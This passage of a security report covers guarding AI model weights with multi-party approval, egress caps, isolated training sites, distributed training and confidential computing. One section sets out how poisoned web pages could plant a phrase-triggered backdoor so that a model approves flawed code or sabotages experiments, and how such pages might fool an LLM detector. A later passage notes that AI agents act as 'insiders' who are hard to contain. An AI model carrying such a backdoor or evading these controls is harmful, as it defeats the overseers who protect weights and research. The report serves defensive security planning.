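Each site has seven "crypto officers", volunteers from outside ICANN who live in various countries. Each holds the key to a deposit box containing smart cards, and the module works only with cards from at least three officers. A separate group of seven holds shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and any five of them can rebuild that key if both sites are lost. The module has no network connection. Staff operate it from a laptop with no hard disk, following a published script while cameras stream the event.

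The people at the ceremony also check what they are signing. Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, prepares the request in advance. Its representative reads out a fingerprint of the request from a separate copy, and the others compare it with the fingerprint shown on the laptop. Anyone can check the resulting signatures.

A ceremony like this suits a key that people need only a few times a year. Between ceremonies, a second key, certified by the first, signs the daily changes to the root zone without a meeting. An AI company would need a similar division. If 10,000 servers each reloaded the model once a month, staff would have to approve about 330 requests a day. Two people spending five minutes each on every request would need 55 hours a day between them, and would probably soon approve requests without reading them. It makes more sense for people to approve each change to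 the list of permitted programs and let the key service release keys to machines that pass attestation.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole $1.46 billion of the cryptocurrency ether from Bybit, an exchange in Dubai, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required at least three people to sign each transaction. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, enforced the rule, so an attacker couldn't bypass it by taking over one of Bybit's servers.

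The approval rule worked as designed. Ledger Insights' *Bybit crypto hack* reports that Safe, which makes the wallet software, found that nobody had compromised the contract. The attackers had changed the web page on which the signers reviewed transactions. NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains that the signers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer but signed a request that gave the attackers control of the wallet.

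Safe said the attackers had compromised a developer's laptop and hijacked active login sessions to get past its multi-factor authentication, according to a statement quoted in *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (The Hacker News, 2025). Safe blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the investigation firm Sygnia found that the malicious code disappeared from Safe's storage two minutes after the theft. These findings come from the companies involved and the investigators they hired, but these sources agree that the altered page deceived the signers.

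Bybit's own computers may have been clean. According to *(Not So) Safe{Wallet}* (2025), Bybit said it had found no malware and that the page's web address was normal. The false display came from a trusted supplier, so a careful inspection of the signers' laptops would probably have found nothing. More signers wouldn't have helped if they had all relied on the same page.

Anthropic makes privileged cloud users log in again every hour and rejects sensitive operations from outside approved networks, so a hijacked session is much less useful on an attacker's own computer. Neither measure stops an attacker who works through an approved employee's laptop during a valid session.

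### What approvers need to see

Approvers need a display that the attacker doesn't control and that describes the request in terms they can check. A company could give each approver a small device that runs only one program, shows the request and signs exactly what it shows. For a release of weights, the device would need to show at least the model, the receiving machine, the program that will run there and the expiry time.

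Some of this information is hard for people to judge. A program's measurement is a long string of characters, and an approver can't tell by looking at it whether an attacker has substituted a different one. The approver needs the correct string from an independent source, as in the root zone ceremony. The separate compilations that Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest could supply it, if each approver compiles the program on an isolated machine.

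Approvers also need to check the written reason for a request. An attacker who controls the company's email and chat can invent a convincing fault and send messages from colleagues' accounts confirming it. An in-person conversation with the colleague who supposedly made the request is much harder to fake.

### Weights that are already in use

An approval rule controls when someone can release or copy the weights. But a server answering customers has already received the key and decrypted the weights, so an attacker who breaks into its serving program doesn't need anyone's approval to copy them.

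Multi-party control is therefore most useful for weights that aren't running, such as backups and drives travelling between buildings. For a drive, releasing the key after the seal inspection could require approval from two people. Such requests should be fairly rare.

Putting a time limit on approved access protects the weights only if the connection is slow. If a researcher gets approval to work with the weights for an hour, an attacker who has compromised the researcher's computer has access for that hour too. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, that is long enough to send out a one-terabyte file of weights 45 times. Over a link limited to one megabit per second, the attacker could send out only 450 MB, less than 0.05% of the file.

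### Delays, emergencies and lost shares

Ordinary problems can disrupt approval by several people, as the root zone ceremonies show. In February 2020, a faulty lock on a safe delayed a ceremony by several days. Two months later, the pandemic stopped most of the officers from travelling, so ICANN held a smaller ceremony and produced enough signatures to cover nine months instead of the usual three. ICANN could do this because it knew in advance what it needed to sign, but an AI company that has to restore a service after an unexpected failure can't prepare its approvals months ahead.

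NIST warns organisations to consider the danger of requiring two people's approval when safety depends on an immediate response. A company can reduce this danger by requiring several people to approve a release of weights but letting any one of them stop a release or erase a key. An attacker could abuse that power to interrupt the service, but not to obtain the model. An emergency procedure that lets one person release weights would be much more dangerous, because an attacker who controls the software can cause the emergency.

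Splitting a key also creates more ways to lose it. The next table assumes that each holder has a 5% chance of losing their share in a year and a 1% chance of giving it to a thief, independently of the others.

| Holders needed | Chance that the company loses the key | Chance that a thief gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 of 2 | 9.8% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.0006% | 0.003% |

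Requiring shares from both of two holders nearly doubles the risk of losing the key compared with a single holder, while requiring any three of seven lowers the risk of both loss and theft. If the lost key protected the only copy of the weights, the company would have to train the model again. These comparisons assume that each share is lost or stolen independently, which is optimistic. If all seven holders store their shares on the same model of device, one firmware flaw could expose every share.

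Holders can replace their shares without changing the key. In the earlier example, they could pick a new random step, such as 4, and add it once to Alice's share, twice to Bob's and three times to Carol's, which gives 3, 10 and 6. A thief who had stolen Alice's old share, 10, and later stole Bob's new one, also 10, would calculate a step of 0 and a key of 10, which is wrong. Two old shares would still reveal the key, so all three holders have to destroy their old shares.

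## Can frontier training run inside an isolated site?

A model in training can't be locked in a vault for months while several people guard the key, as a backup of a finished model can. For weeks or months, staff feed the model data, change its code, replace broken machines and study its mistakes. Much of what they need comes from outside the building.

An egress limit restricts only the data that leaves a site, so the site can take in enormous amounts of data and still protect its weights. The examples below assume a model with 2 TB of weights (a trillion parameters at two bytes each) and an enclave that may send out 10 GB a day. A thief who used the whole limit would need 200 days to steal an uncompressed copy.

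### What a training run needs from outside

Developers rarely publish how much data each activity uses, so the amounts in the table are illustrative.

| Need | Direction | Rough amount | How an isolated site could meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | In | 40 TB | Copy it in before training |
| Images, sound and video | In | 10,000 TB | Copy them in over several days |
| Software packages and fixes | In | Gigabytes a week | Keep local copies and update them after screening |
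| Practice on websites and tools | Both ways, continuously | 10 GB a day out, more in | Build copies inside |
| Vendor engineers | People and parts in, fault reports out | Little data | Train the site's own staff and escort visitors |
| Remote researchers | Both ways | 18 GB a day out for each streamed screen | Open secure offices on the isolated network |
| Logs for finding faults | Out | 350 GB a day, or 35 MB if summarised | Analyse them inside |

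Training text is the easiest to supply. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would need 20 trillion tokens, or about 40 TB at two bytes each. A one-way link at 10 gigabits per second could deliver that in nine hours, and a link ten times faster could deliver the images, sound and video in about nine days. The site would not have to send anything back, except perhaps a short list of damaged files to resend.

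Some systems learn from data as it arrives. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of fraud detection, where delaying the data to screen it would defeat the purpose. But a language model can usually wait a day for new text.

An isolated site also has to bring software in. Programmers normally download packages from public collections whenever they need them, but the site can keep its own copy of the ones it uses. Urgent fixes are harder to handle, since a known flaw stays open while the site screens the fix, and rushing the screening gives an attacker a way to bring in hostile code. An air gap makes the delay less dangerous because an outsider can't reach the flawed machine directly.

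Reinforcement learning is harder to isolate, because the model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. To book a flight or repair a program, it has to act, see the result and act again. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues rules out training on live websites, because even its outer network has no external connections. A company could instead build copies of shops, forums and office software, but these would go out of date and might miss the odd behaviour of the originals.

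Coding tasks create a further problem. The model runs in a Weight Enclave, which accepts only tested and signed code, and nobody can test and sign every program a model writes during training. In the draft, experiments written by models run on confined machines in the outer network, so training on coding tasks would presumably mean sending each program out across the capped boundary. A million attempts a day at 5,000 tokens each would use the whole 10 GB cap. The results could come back freely, since the cap doesn't apply to incoming data.

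Remote work would be even more restricted. Streaming an enclave's screen to one researcher at five megabits per second uses 18 GB in an eight-hour day, which alone would exceed the limit. The draft allows remote offices, but every access point must be in a hardened room, which rules out working from home.

### Finding faults without sending the evidence out

Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware failures in large clusters occur daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a training run that lasts weeks. If 5% of 100,000 accelerators fail each year, staff have to deal with about 14 failures a day. A supplier's engineer would normally ask for logs and perhaps connect remotely. At an isolated site, the engineer has to come in with an escort, or the company has to train its own staff to do the work.

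If each of 100,000 accelerators records 100 readings every ten seconds, their ordinary logs come to about 350 GB a day, 35 times the limit. Averaging the readings into 1,000 numbers for the whole cluster every ten seconds reduces this to 35 MB a day. The averages are enough to show that training has gone wrong, but often not which chip caused it.

The most useful evidence for diagnosing a failure may contain the model itself. When a program crashes, engineers often save everything in the machine's memory, which on a training server includes weights. They also restart failed runs from checkpoints, which are full copies of the model that training software saves at intervals. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that these copies are portable.

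Some faults don't cause a crash. In silent data corruption, which Guo and Tomlinson count among the threats to AI data centres, a defective chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error. To find the fault, staff may have to repeat calculations on another chip and compare the results, and they would have to do this inside the enclave.

Debugging is therefore possible in isolation, but the people and tools have to go to the data. A site that relied on its suppliers to diagnose faults remotely would soon have to stand idle or make exceptions to its own rules. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that the cost of lost computing time also complicates decisions about containing a break-in. Managers may be reluctant to stop a run because of a suspected theft when each idle hour is expensive.

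### One exchange in 200 days

Companies sometimes want to train one model across several buildings because a single site lacks the power or cooling. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects data centres with dedicated optical fibre for this purpose. A cap on outgoing data makes such training extremely slow.

During training, many copies of the model work on different text. After each step they exchange gradients, the numbers that specify how to adjust each weight. Each weight has one gradient, so a full exchange is about as large as the model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate 1.34 TB for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. They consider ten seconds a reasonable length for a step.

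For a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange is 2 TB. At a cap of 10 GB a day, sending it takes 200 days, as long as stealing the uncompressed weights would. Choosing a different cap doesn't help, because any cap delays an uncompressed exchange and an uncompressed theft equally. If the whole training run fits in one building, the exchanges never cross the boundary, so the cap doesn't delay them.

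DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) lets sites exchange data much less often. As *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) explains, each site starts with the same weights, trains alone for many steps and then shares only the total change in its weights. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and, after 500 steps, reaches 1.06 at one site and 1.02 at the other. The average change is 0.04, so in the simplest version both sites continue from 1.04. DiLoCo also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, which improves the result.

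The method works well on fairly small models. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google used about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth to train models with up to 9 billion parameters that matched conventionally trained ones. Google DeepMind (2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Even the slowest of these links, which are ordinary by data centre standards, could carry over 2,000 times as much data as a cap of 10 GB a day would allow.

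Other teams have trained models over the public internet. *Agora* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters, and *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes one with 72 billion. Participants in the 72-billion-parameter run exchanged updates infrequently and compressed them more than 146-fold. A trillion-parameter model would be about 14 times the size of that model.

Rarer exchanges can also make the model slightly worse. *AutoLoCo* (2026) reports a prediction error on new text of 2.723 with an exchange at every step, compared with 2.802 for DiLoCo, which used 100 exchanges. Its method for deciding when to synchronise reached 2.784 with 73 exchanges.

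The next table applies these savings to the trillion-parameter model, assuming ten-second steps. Because it combines results from different experiments, it only estimates the traffic and does not predict that training would succeed.

| How often the sites exchange updates | Data per site for one day of training | Time to send it at 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 17,280 TB | 4,700 years |
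| Every 500 steps | 35 TB | 9.5 years |
| Every 500 steps, compressed 146-fold | 237 GB | 24 days |
| Once a day | 2 TB | 200 days |
| Once a day, compressed 146-fold | 14 GB | 1.4 days |

Compressed daily exchanges would slightly exceed the cap. The owner could make them fit by exchanging updates every other day or by raising the cap to 14 GB a day, which would cut the time needed to steal the uncompressed weights to about 143 days. A larger concern is that the model might not learn properly with such infrequent exchanges. A day contains 8,640 training steps, while Sarbakysh and Moskvin exchanged updates every 500 steps in a small test on four accelerators. Douillard and colleagues synchronised each part of their models every 24 steps.

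### Carrying updates by hand

Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites could instead carry a daily exchange on an encrypted drive. They call the idea speculative and apply it only to reinforcement learning. That limit makes sense because, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin note, reinforcement learning combines a lot of inference with a little conventional training. Sites could spend most of the day generating attempts at tasks and need fewer exchanges.

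A 2 TB update fits on one drive, and delivering it daily would move 200 times as much data as the capped link allows. But if a courier takes six hours, each site must either wait or train for about 2,160 steps without the other's latest changes. In the Google experiments, training continued for only two steps while an update was in transit.

Each daily delivery is also a chance to steal the weights. An encrypted drive of gradients looks the same from outside as an encrypted drive of weights, and both hold about 2 TB. If an attacker controlled the sending computers, the guards could deliver a stolen model without knowing it. Protection would then depend on preventing anyone except the receiving enclave from getting both the drive and its key.

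For now, a company that wants to follow the draft should plan for a single site with enough power for its largest run. The choice of land and electricity supply therefore becomes part of the security plan several years before the company trains the model.

### When the training data is the attack

A one-way link keeps the weights from leaving by that route, but it lets an attacker's material in. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of torchtriton, a malicious package that attackers used against the software library PyTorch in December 2022. It copied files such as login keys from programmers' machines and sent them out disguised as lookups of internet addresses. An air gap would have blocked the lookups, but the package would still have run.

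Text can be dangerous even if no computer runs it as a program. An attacker who expects a company to collect text from public websites can publish pages that give a model a backdoor, which makes it behave differently when it sees a particular phrase. The attacker doesn't need a connection to the finished model, because the phrase can arrive later in another batch of downloaded pages. The model might then approve flawed code or sabotage an experiment. An egress limit would still slow the theft of the weights, but it would not prevent the sabotage.

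Thiergart and colleagues therefore treat poisoned training data, and prompts designed to make a model break its rules, as malicious code. They want the site to screen every kind of data its models can read, including images, sound and configuration files, with stricter thresholds for training data and infrastructure code. The owner must also record which version of the detector checked each item, so that staff can rescan it when the detector improves.

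They call reliable detection an open research problem and say that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A virus scanner can look for suspicious behaviour in a program, but a poisoned page may contain only ordinary sentences, and its effect appears after the model has learned from it along with billions of other pages. An attacker with a copy of the detector can keep rewriting a page until it passes. If the detector is itself a language model, the page can include instructions meant to mislead it.

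Human review can't make up for a weak detector at this scale. Suppose the 20 trillion tokens come from 20 billion documents and the detector flags one in 1,000. Reviewers would have 20 million documents to read. At a minute each, that is about 330,000 hours, or roughly 185 years of work for one full-time employee. The draft lets the owner review a sample, which helps measure how well the detector works but leaves most flagged documents unchecked by a human.

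Companies that train on public text over an ordinary connection already face this problem. Isolation makes the data easier to check, because the owner can examine a fixed collection before training starts instead of a stream that changes every hour.

### Research inside and outside a Weight Enclave

Under the draft's two-layer design, researchers could use the outer network to try programs on less sensitive models and send questions to the protected model. Anything that reads or changes the protected weights would have to run in an enclave and follow its rules on signed code.

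Fine-tuning fits this arrangement fairly well. Staff prepare examples on the outer network and send them into the enclave, where an approved program trains the model on them. The new weights stay inside, and only test scores and sample answers come out. Most experiments change only the examples or a few settings, so many can use the same signed program.

Interpretability research is poorly suited to an isolated site, because researchers need to look at the numbers inside the model. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each produces 16,000 internal numbers per token. At two bytes each, that is 3.2 MB per token, so a text of 10,000 tokens produces 32 GB, which is more than the enclave is allowed to send out in three days. Exporting these numbers could also expose the weights, because someone with enough examples of a simple layer's inputs and outputs can calculate its weights, much as one solves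 simultaneous equations.

The analysis therefore has to run inside the site, and only a summary can leave. A researcher might write a measurement program and test it on a small public model in the outer network, submit it for signing, run it on the protected model and receive a page of results. If signing takes a day, an idea that needs 20 attempts takes 20 working days, but the same researcher might finish it in an afternoon on an unprotected machine.

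An approved toolkit could avoid much of this delay by letting researchers choose which layer to measure and which statistic to calculate without submitting new code each time. But a more flexible toolkit gives an attacker more ways to combine operations to steal the weights, as in the example of multiplying them by the identity matrix.

Isolation may hinder safety research most. Interpretability is one way to find out whether a model has hidden aims or a backdoor, and the models that need the strictest protection are probably also the ones researchers most need to examine. A company could reduce this problem by giving interpretability staff priority for code review and for sending data out of the site.

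### Experience from classified computing

Governments have run large computers in isolation for decades. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has more than 40,000 accelerators and simulates nuclear weapons on a classified network. Scientists used it for unclassified work during testing, before the laboratory moved it to that network. Livermore also has a smaller machine of the same design, Tuolumne, for unclassified research.

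An AI company could copy both practices. Suppliers could install and test a cluster while it holds nothing secret, and researchers could develop their methods on a similar machine outside the enclave. El Capitan is also good evidence that staff can keep tens of thousands of accelerators working without an internet connection.

The example of weapons laboratories is weaker evidence about AI research, because the laboratories use simulation programs that their own staff have maintained for many years, while AI researchers depend on public software that changes every week. Guo and Tomlinson compare the two kinds of site and find that the externally connected part of an AI data centre has to do significantly more. It brings in outside data and may handle customer requests, while the storage behind it may share models with other organisations. A site that only trains models would not have to serve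 customers, but it would still need outside data.

AI companies have published very little about how much security slows their research. No public measurement appears to compare the same team's work before and after a move to an isolated network. The Institute for Security and Technology acknowledges a tension between reaching SL5 and staying productive. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* recommends starting such projects early, because engineers forced to adopt a hurried solution in an emergency would lose more time. This is plausible, and a company could test it by moving one team to an isolated network for three months and counting how many experiments the team finishes.

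### Would automated research make isolation easier?

Thiergart and colleagues expect that, once a company is close to automating AI research, its models will be worth more for internal research than for serving customers, so the company would lose less commercially by keeping them at a disconnected site. AI systems doing research wouldn't need to travel, work from home or use another company's coding assistant. They could read logs inside the enclave and write replacements for some outside software. Fewer people would enter the site, so the company would have fewer employees to vet.

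Automation could also reduce traffic across the boundary. If a protected model planned 100,000 experiments a day in 500 tokens each, the plans would total only 100 MB. Less capable models in the outer network could then write and run the programs, as the draft suggests. Sending complete programs of 20,000 tokens instead would take 4 GB a day, which is still under the example limit.

The opposing argument is that automated researchers would be harder to contain than human ones. Guo and Tomlinson say that AI agents' autonomy makes them "insiders" too. A model that writes thousands of programs a day produces far more code than people can review, and a poisoned document could influence all of it. Delays would also hold up more research. If AI systems could do a month of today's research in a day, waiting a day for a signature would set the company back by that much, and it would be under pressure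 to let the models approve their own code.

It is also unclear how soon people will no longer be needed. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter saying that these companies were close to fully automating AI research. An August report from IFP, an American think tank, found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, records much more disagreement. Some experts there saw AI research tools as a mundane extension of existing software.

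Automation probably makes it easier to isolate the site but harder to control what happens inside. A company could do without remote access and most outside services once its models do the routine work. It would still need people to decide which code may access the weights, and they would have to review far more code than they do now.

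## What the protections cost when serving a model

Some protections add to the cost of every answer a company's finished model gives a customer. If encryption slows every accelerator by 5%, the company needs about 5% more accelerators to serve the same customers. If it slows them by 25%, the company needs a third more.

More measurements have been published for confidential computing than for any other protection, because anyone who rents a suitable server can run the same model with the protection on and off. The results range from almost no slowdown to answers that take more than twice as long, and much of this variation comes from software.

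### Measured slowdowns

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports some of the smallest slowdowns. On a server with B300 accelerators, a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model lost between 1.0% and 7.5% of its throughput (tokens generated per second), depending on the load and the length of the prompts. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but the average over its 14 settings is about 96%. NVIDIA also lists the delay before the first token among its measurements but leaves the results out of its table.

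Engineers outside NVIDIA, at Confidential.ai, reported similar results in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, on tuned software. The protections reduced performance by about 3% on eight B200s and 1.5% on four. Using eight accelerators instead of four therefore doubled the loss, and it added little speed because four already generated 94% as much text.

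Software not adapted to encryption does much worse. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured a 26% loss for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on one B300. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on a rented H100. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% relative to the slower, protected speed, which equal losses of 15% and 17% relative to the unprotected speed. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found losses of only 4% to 8% on the H100.

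| Measured by | Accelerators | Model | Load | Throughput lost | Extra delay to first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0% to 7.5% | Not published |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | Eight B200s, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 at once | About 3% | Not given |
| The same | One B200, untuned software | Qwen3-8B | 64 at once | 39% | 58% |
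| Yin and Wang | One B300, default settings | Qwen3.6-27B | 128 at once | 26% | Not given |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 a second | 15% | 22% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 a second | 17% | 28% |

*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports the widest range of slowdowns. On Blackwell accelerators, encryption lengthened the gap between tokens by about 1% with tuned software and about 30% with untuned software under heavy load. With untuned software and few requests, the gap more than doubled. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which runs customers' models in TEEs and would benefit from low figures, so their high figures are fairly believable. Most of their results and Yin and Wang's come from single runs, so small differences between tests mean little.

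### Where the time goes

Encryption barely slows the arithmetic. Yin and Wang found that a B300 multiplied large tables of numbers at 99.8% of its normal speed, because the data in its memory stays unencrypted behind an access barrier. Performance drops when data or commands cross a link.

The main processor sends the accelerator commands at every step, and encryption slows each one. In one test in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a 9-billion-parameter model answered eight requests at once on one B200. The software sent about 185 commands for each new token, and each command took 12 microseconds longer than usual. That added about 2.2 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step and cut throughput by a third. Engineers can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a series of commands in advance and starting it with a single command. In a simplified test,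 this reduced an encrypted step from 2.4 times its normal length to 1.04 times.

Encryption also slows serving by making the main processor wait. The accelerator sends each new token back to the processor, which normally prepares the next step during the copy. With encryption, the processor can't start that work until the copy finishes, so the accelerator sits idle. Tuned software moves the waiting to a separate part of the program. In one test, Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost performance just by changing a setting.

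Accelerators that share a model must exchange partial results. On B200s, encrypting the links between them reduced the links' capacity by 10% to 18% and raised the delay for a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The slower exchanges affect reading a prompt more than writing an answer, so throughput falls most when answers are short. MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14% of its throughput with 256-token answers but only about 1% with 2,048-token answers.

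### Why one accelerator is a poor guide

A test on a single accelerator doesn't measure the performance lost to protecting links between accelerators. Higher load can also reduce the loss on one accelerator but increase it on several. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that one H200 lost less performance as it handled more requests at once. On eight B200s, the loss for MiniMax-M2.7 grew from roughly zero with up to eight simultaneous requests to 5.4% with 64.

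Commands become slower too. In a group of eight B200s, encryption added about 31 microseconds to each command instead of 12. Verma and Drean saw a similar jump on B300s but not on the older Hopper chips, and could not explain it.

None of these tests covers a model spread across several servers. Confidential computing blocks the usual direct transfers between accelerators in different servers, so the data must go through the main processors. This could significantly slow a service that reads prompts on one group of machines and writes answers on another, but the Confidential.ai engineers did not measure the effect.

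Faster accelerators may also lose a larger share of their speed to encryption. Yin and Wang found that the same software lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the faster B300, because the B300 speeds up arithmetic but not encrypted transfers. VentureBeat lists NVIDIA's Rubin as capable of 2.5 times as much arithmetic per accelerator as Blackwell. NVIDIA promises performance on Rubin comparable to running without encryption, but if the transfers don't speed up as well, measurements from Blackwell will understate the loss on Rubin.

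### The same model in many places

Large developers rarely serve a model from one building or on one kind of chip. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an account from early 2026, reports that Anthropic trains and runs models on Amazon's and Google's own chips as well as NVIDIA's, and that OpenAI had arranged to add chips from AMD and Broadcom.

Suppliers have disclosed some of the hardware and cloud companies that developers use. In June 2026, NVIDIA named Anthropic among the developers using CoreWeave, another cloud company. NVIDIA also said that OpenAI had trained and served GPT-5.3-Codex entirely on its 72-accelerator GB200 racks. Lambda, which rents out accelerators, says it is rarely the only provider for a customer of that size.

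According to elsiejang1, only NVIDIA's accelerators appeared to have a TEE on the chip, and a Google representative had confirmed in October 2025 that Google's did not. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback that connects an accelerator without its own TEE to the main processor's TEE, but this may leak information through side channels.

Keeping a model off chips that lack a trusted execution environment (TEE) could reduce serving capacity far more than encryption does. Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators and half of them lack a TEE. If encryption slows the protected half by 3%, the company loses the equivalent of 1,500 accelerators. Keeping the model off the other half makes 50,000 accelerators unavailable for serving it.

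Each extra site also needs its own egress limit, and the limits have to leave room for failures. If ten sites share the traffic equally and one goes down, the other nine must each send 11% more. With only two sites, each must be able to carry all the traffic, so the combined limit is double the normal traffic, which halves the time a thief who controls both sites needs to steal the weights.

Staff costs also grow with the number of sites. Keeping the SL5 draft's two custodians in a Red Zone around the clock takes 8.4 people each working 40 hours a week, without allowing for holidays and sickness. Ten sites with one such room each would need at least 84 highly vetted people, plus guards.

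A thief needs only one copy of the weights and can choose the site with the weakest protection, so encrypting the weights perfectly at nine sites gives little security if a tenth keeps them readable on ordinary servers. Adding sites raises the risk even if all are equally secure. If each of ten sites had an independent 1% chance of a theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 9.6%.

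Yin and Wang point out that a customer who rents several accelerators in a shared B300 server also can't verify the host software that configures the links between them. The traffic on the links is encrypted, but the customer still has to trust the cloud company to configure them.

### Updates, faults and sudden demand

Freezing the software makes a site easier to secure, but the lowest overheads depend on recent patches. Even NVIDIA's test used changes that its engineers had proposed to two public software projects. A site that froze its software before such a patch might run a third slower than necessary until the next approved update.

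Each time staff update the software, they also have to change the list of approved programs in each site's key service. For a company with ten sites and three kinds of chip, one urgent fix could mean three separate builds and ten list changes. A site that falls behind either keeps running the flawed program or stops serving customers.

The protections also make faults harder to find. With encryption on, NVIDIA's profiling tool still runs, but it stops recording what happens inside the accelerator. Some timers return negative values, which can lead software to choose slow calculation methods. The Confidential.ai engineers once measured a 16% performance loss when the true figure was about 2%, because earlier programs had left an accelerator in a bad state. They recommend restarting the machine before each test, which is disruptive when the server is handling customer requests. Sealed enclosures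 would add downtime for physical repairs.

Encryption also makes a server reach its limit at a lower load. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B stopped gaining speed at 32 simultaneous requests with protection on and at about 40 without it. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 21 seconds with protection and 3 seconds without. The researchers suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity on similar machines, then testing with real traffic.

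How quickly an operator can add servers depends on how fast they load the model. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model into a protected B300 with the standard program, but only 8.4 seconds with one they had rewritten for encryption. At these speeds, loading 1 TB through one accelerator would take about 75 minutes with the standard program and just over two minutes with the rewritten one. Splitting the work among several accelerators could shorten this. NVIDIA says attestation normally happens once at start-up and doesn't delay individual requests, but none of these tests measured how long it takes.

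A company facing a sudden rise in demand can normally rent servers from another cloud. Under strict protection, it can use those servers only if their site already has a suitable egress limit, key service and guards. It therefore has to pay for spare sites in advance or turn customers away.

### Costs without public figures

The measurements above cover computing time, which may be the smaller part of the total cost. No developer appears to have published what it spends on guarding weights at each site, running key services, maintaining separate versions for different chips, or keeping spare capacity for emergencies. There also seem to be no public figures for revenue lost to egress limits or delayed updates. Nevo's estimate for full-scale SL5 facilities doesn't show the cost of adding one protected site to an existing service.

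### Three deployments compared

The comparison below is this report's own judgement. It assumes a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, a research model that 1,000 employees use, and a government service that answers 10,000 specialist questions a day.

| Control | Public chatbot | Internal research model | Government service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress limit | Loose, mainly against fast theft | A few gigabytes a day | Tens of megabytes a day |
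| Air gap | No | Yes, with research tools inside | Yes, with fixed software |
| TEE | Yes, on chips that support it | For answering questions, but not yet for large training runs | Yes |
| Replay of answers | A sample | A sample, or all answers that leave the site | All answers |
| Tamper-responsive enclosures | At the company's own sites, if tests succeed | Around servers that rarely need changes | Yes, if tests succeed |
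| Approval by several people | For new programs and keys | The same, plus exports of weights | For every change |

The chatbot can probably tolerate a few per cent of overhead from encryption, but not long delays or a tight limit on its answers. Compressing answers would add only a small delay, but replaying every answer would take too much time and computing. Its owner would do better to tune the serving software first and keep the most capable model off sites that lack a TEE, which could still serve older models.

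A strict egress limit is workable for the research model because most of its output stays inside the company. Encryption is a bigger burden during training. The Confidential.ai tests showed losses of 10% to 13% on eight accelerators, and Verma and Drean measured 18% to 32% with different models and training methods. Neither test covered a large run, in which thousands of accelerators also have to exchange data between servers. For now, an isolated building looks like better protection for training than a TEE, though it would slow researchers' access to outside tools.

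The government service can operate under nearly all the controls, since few people use it and many of their questions can wait. RAND recommends its restricted sites for this use. The controls are a problem in an emergency, when demand rises and delays matter most. If the agency expects ten times its normal traffic in a crisis, it has to leave about 90% of its accelerators idle at other times, because an isolated site can't use a public cloud for extra capacity.
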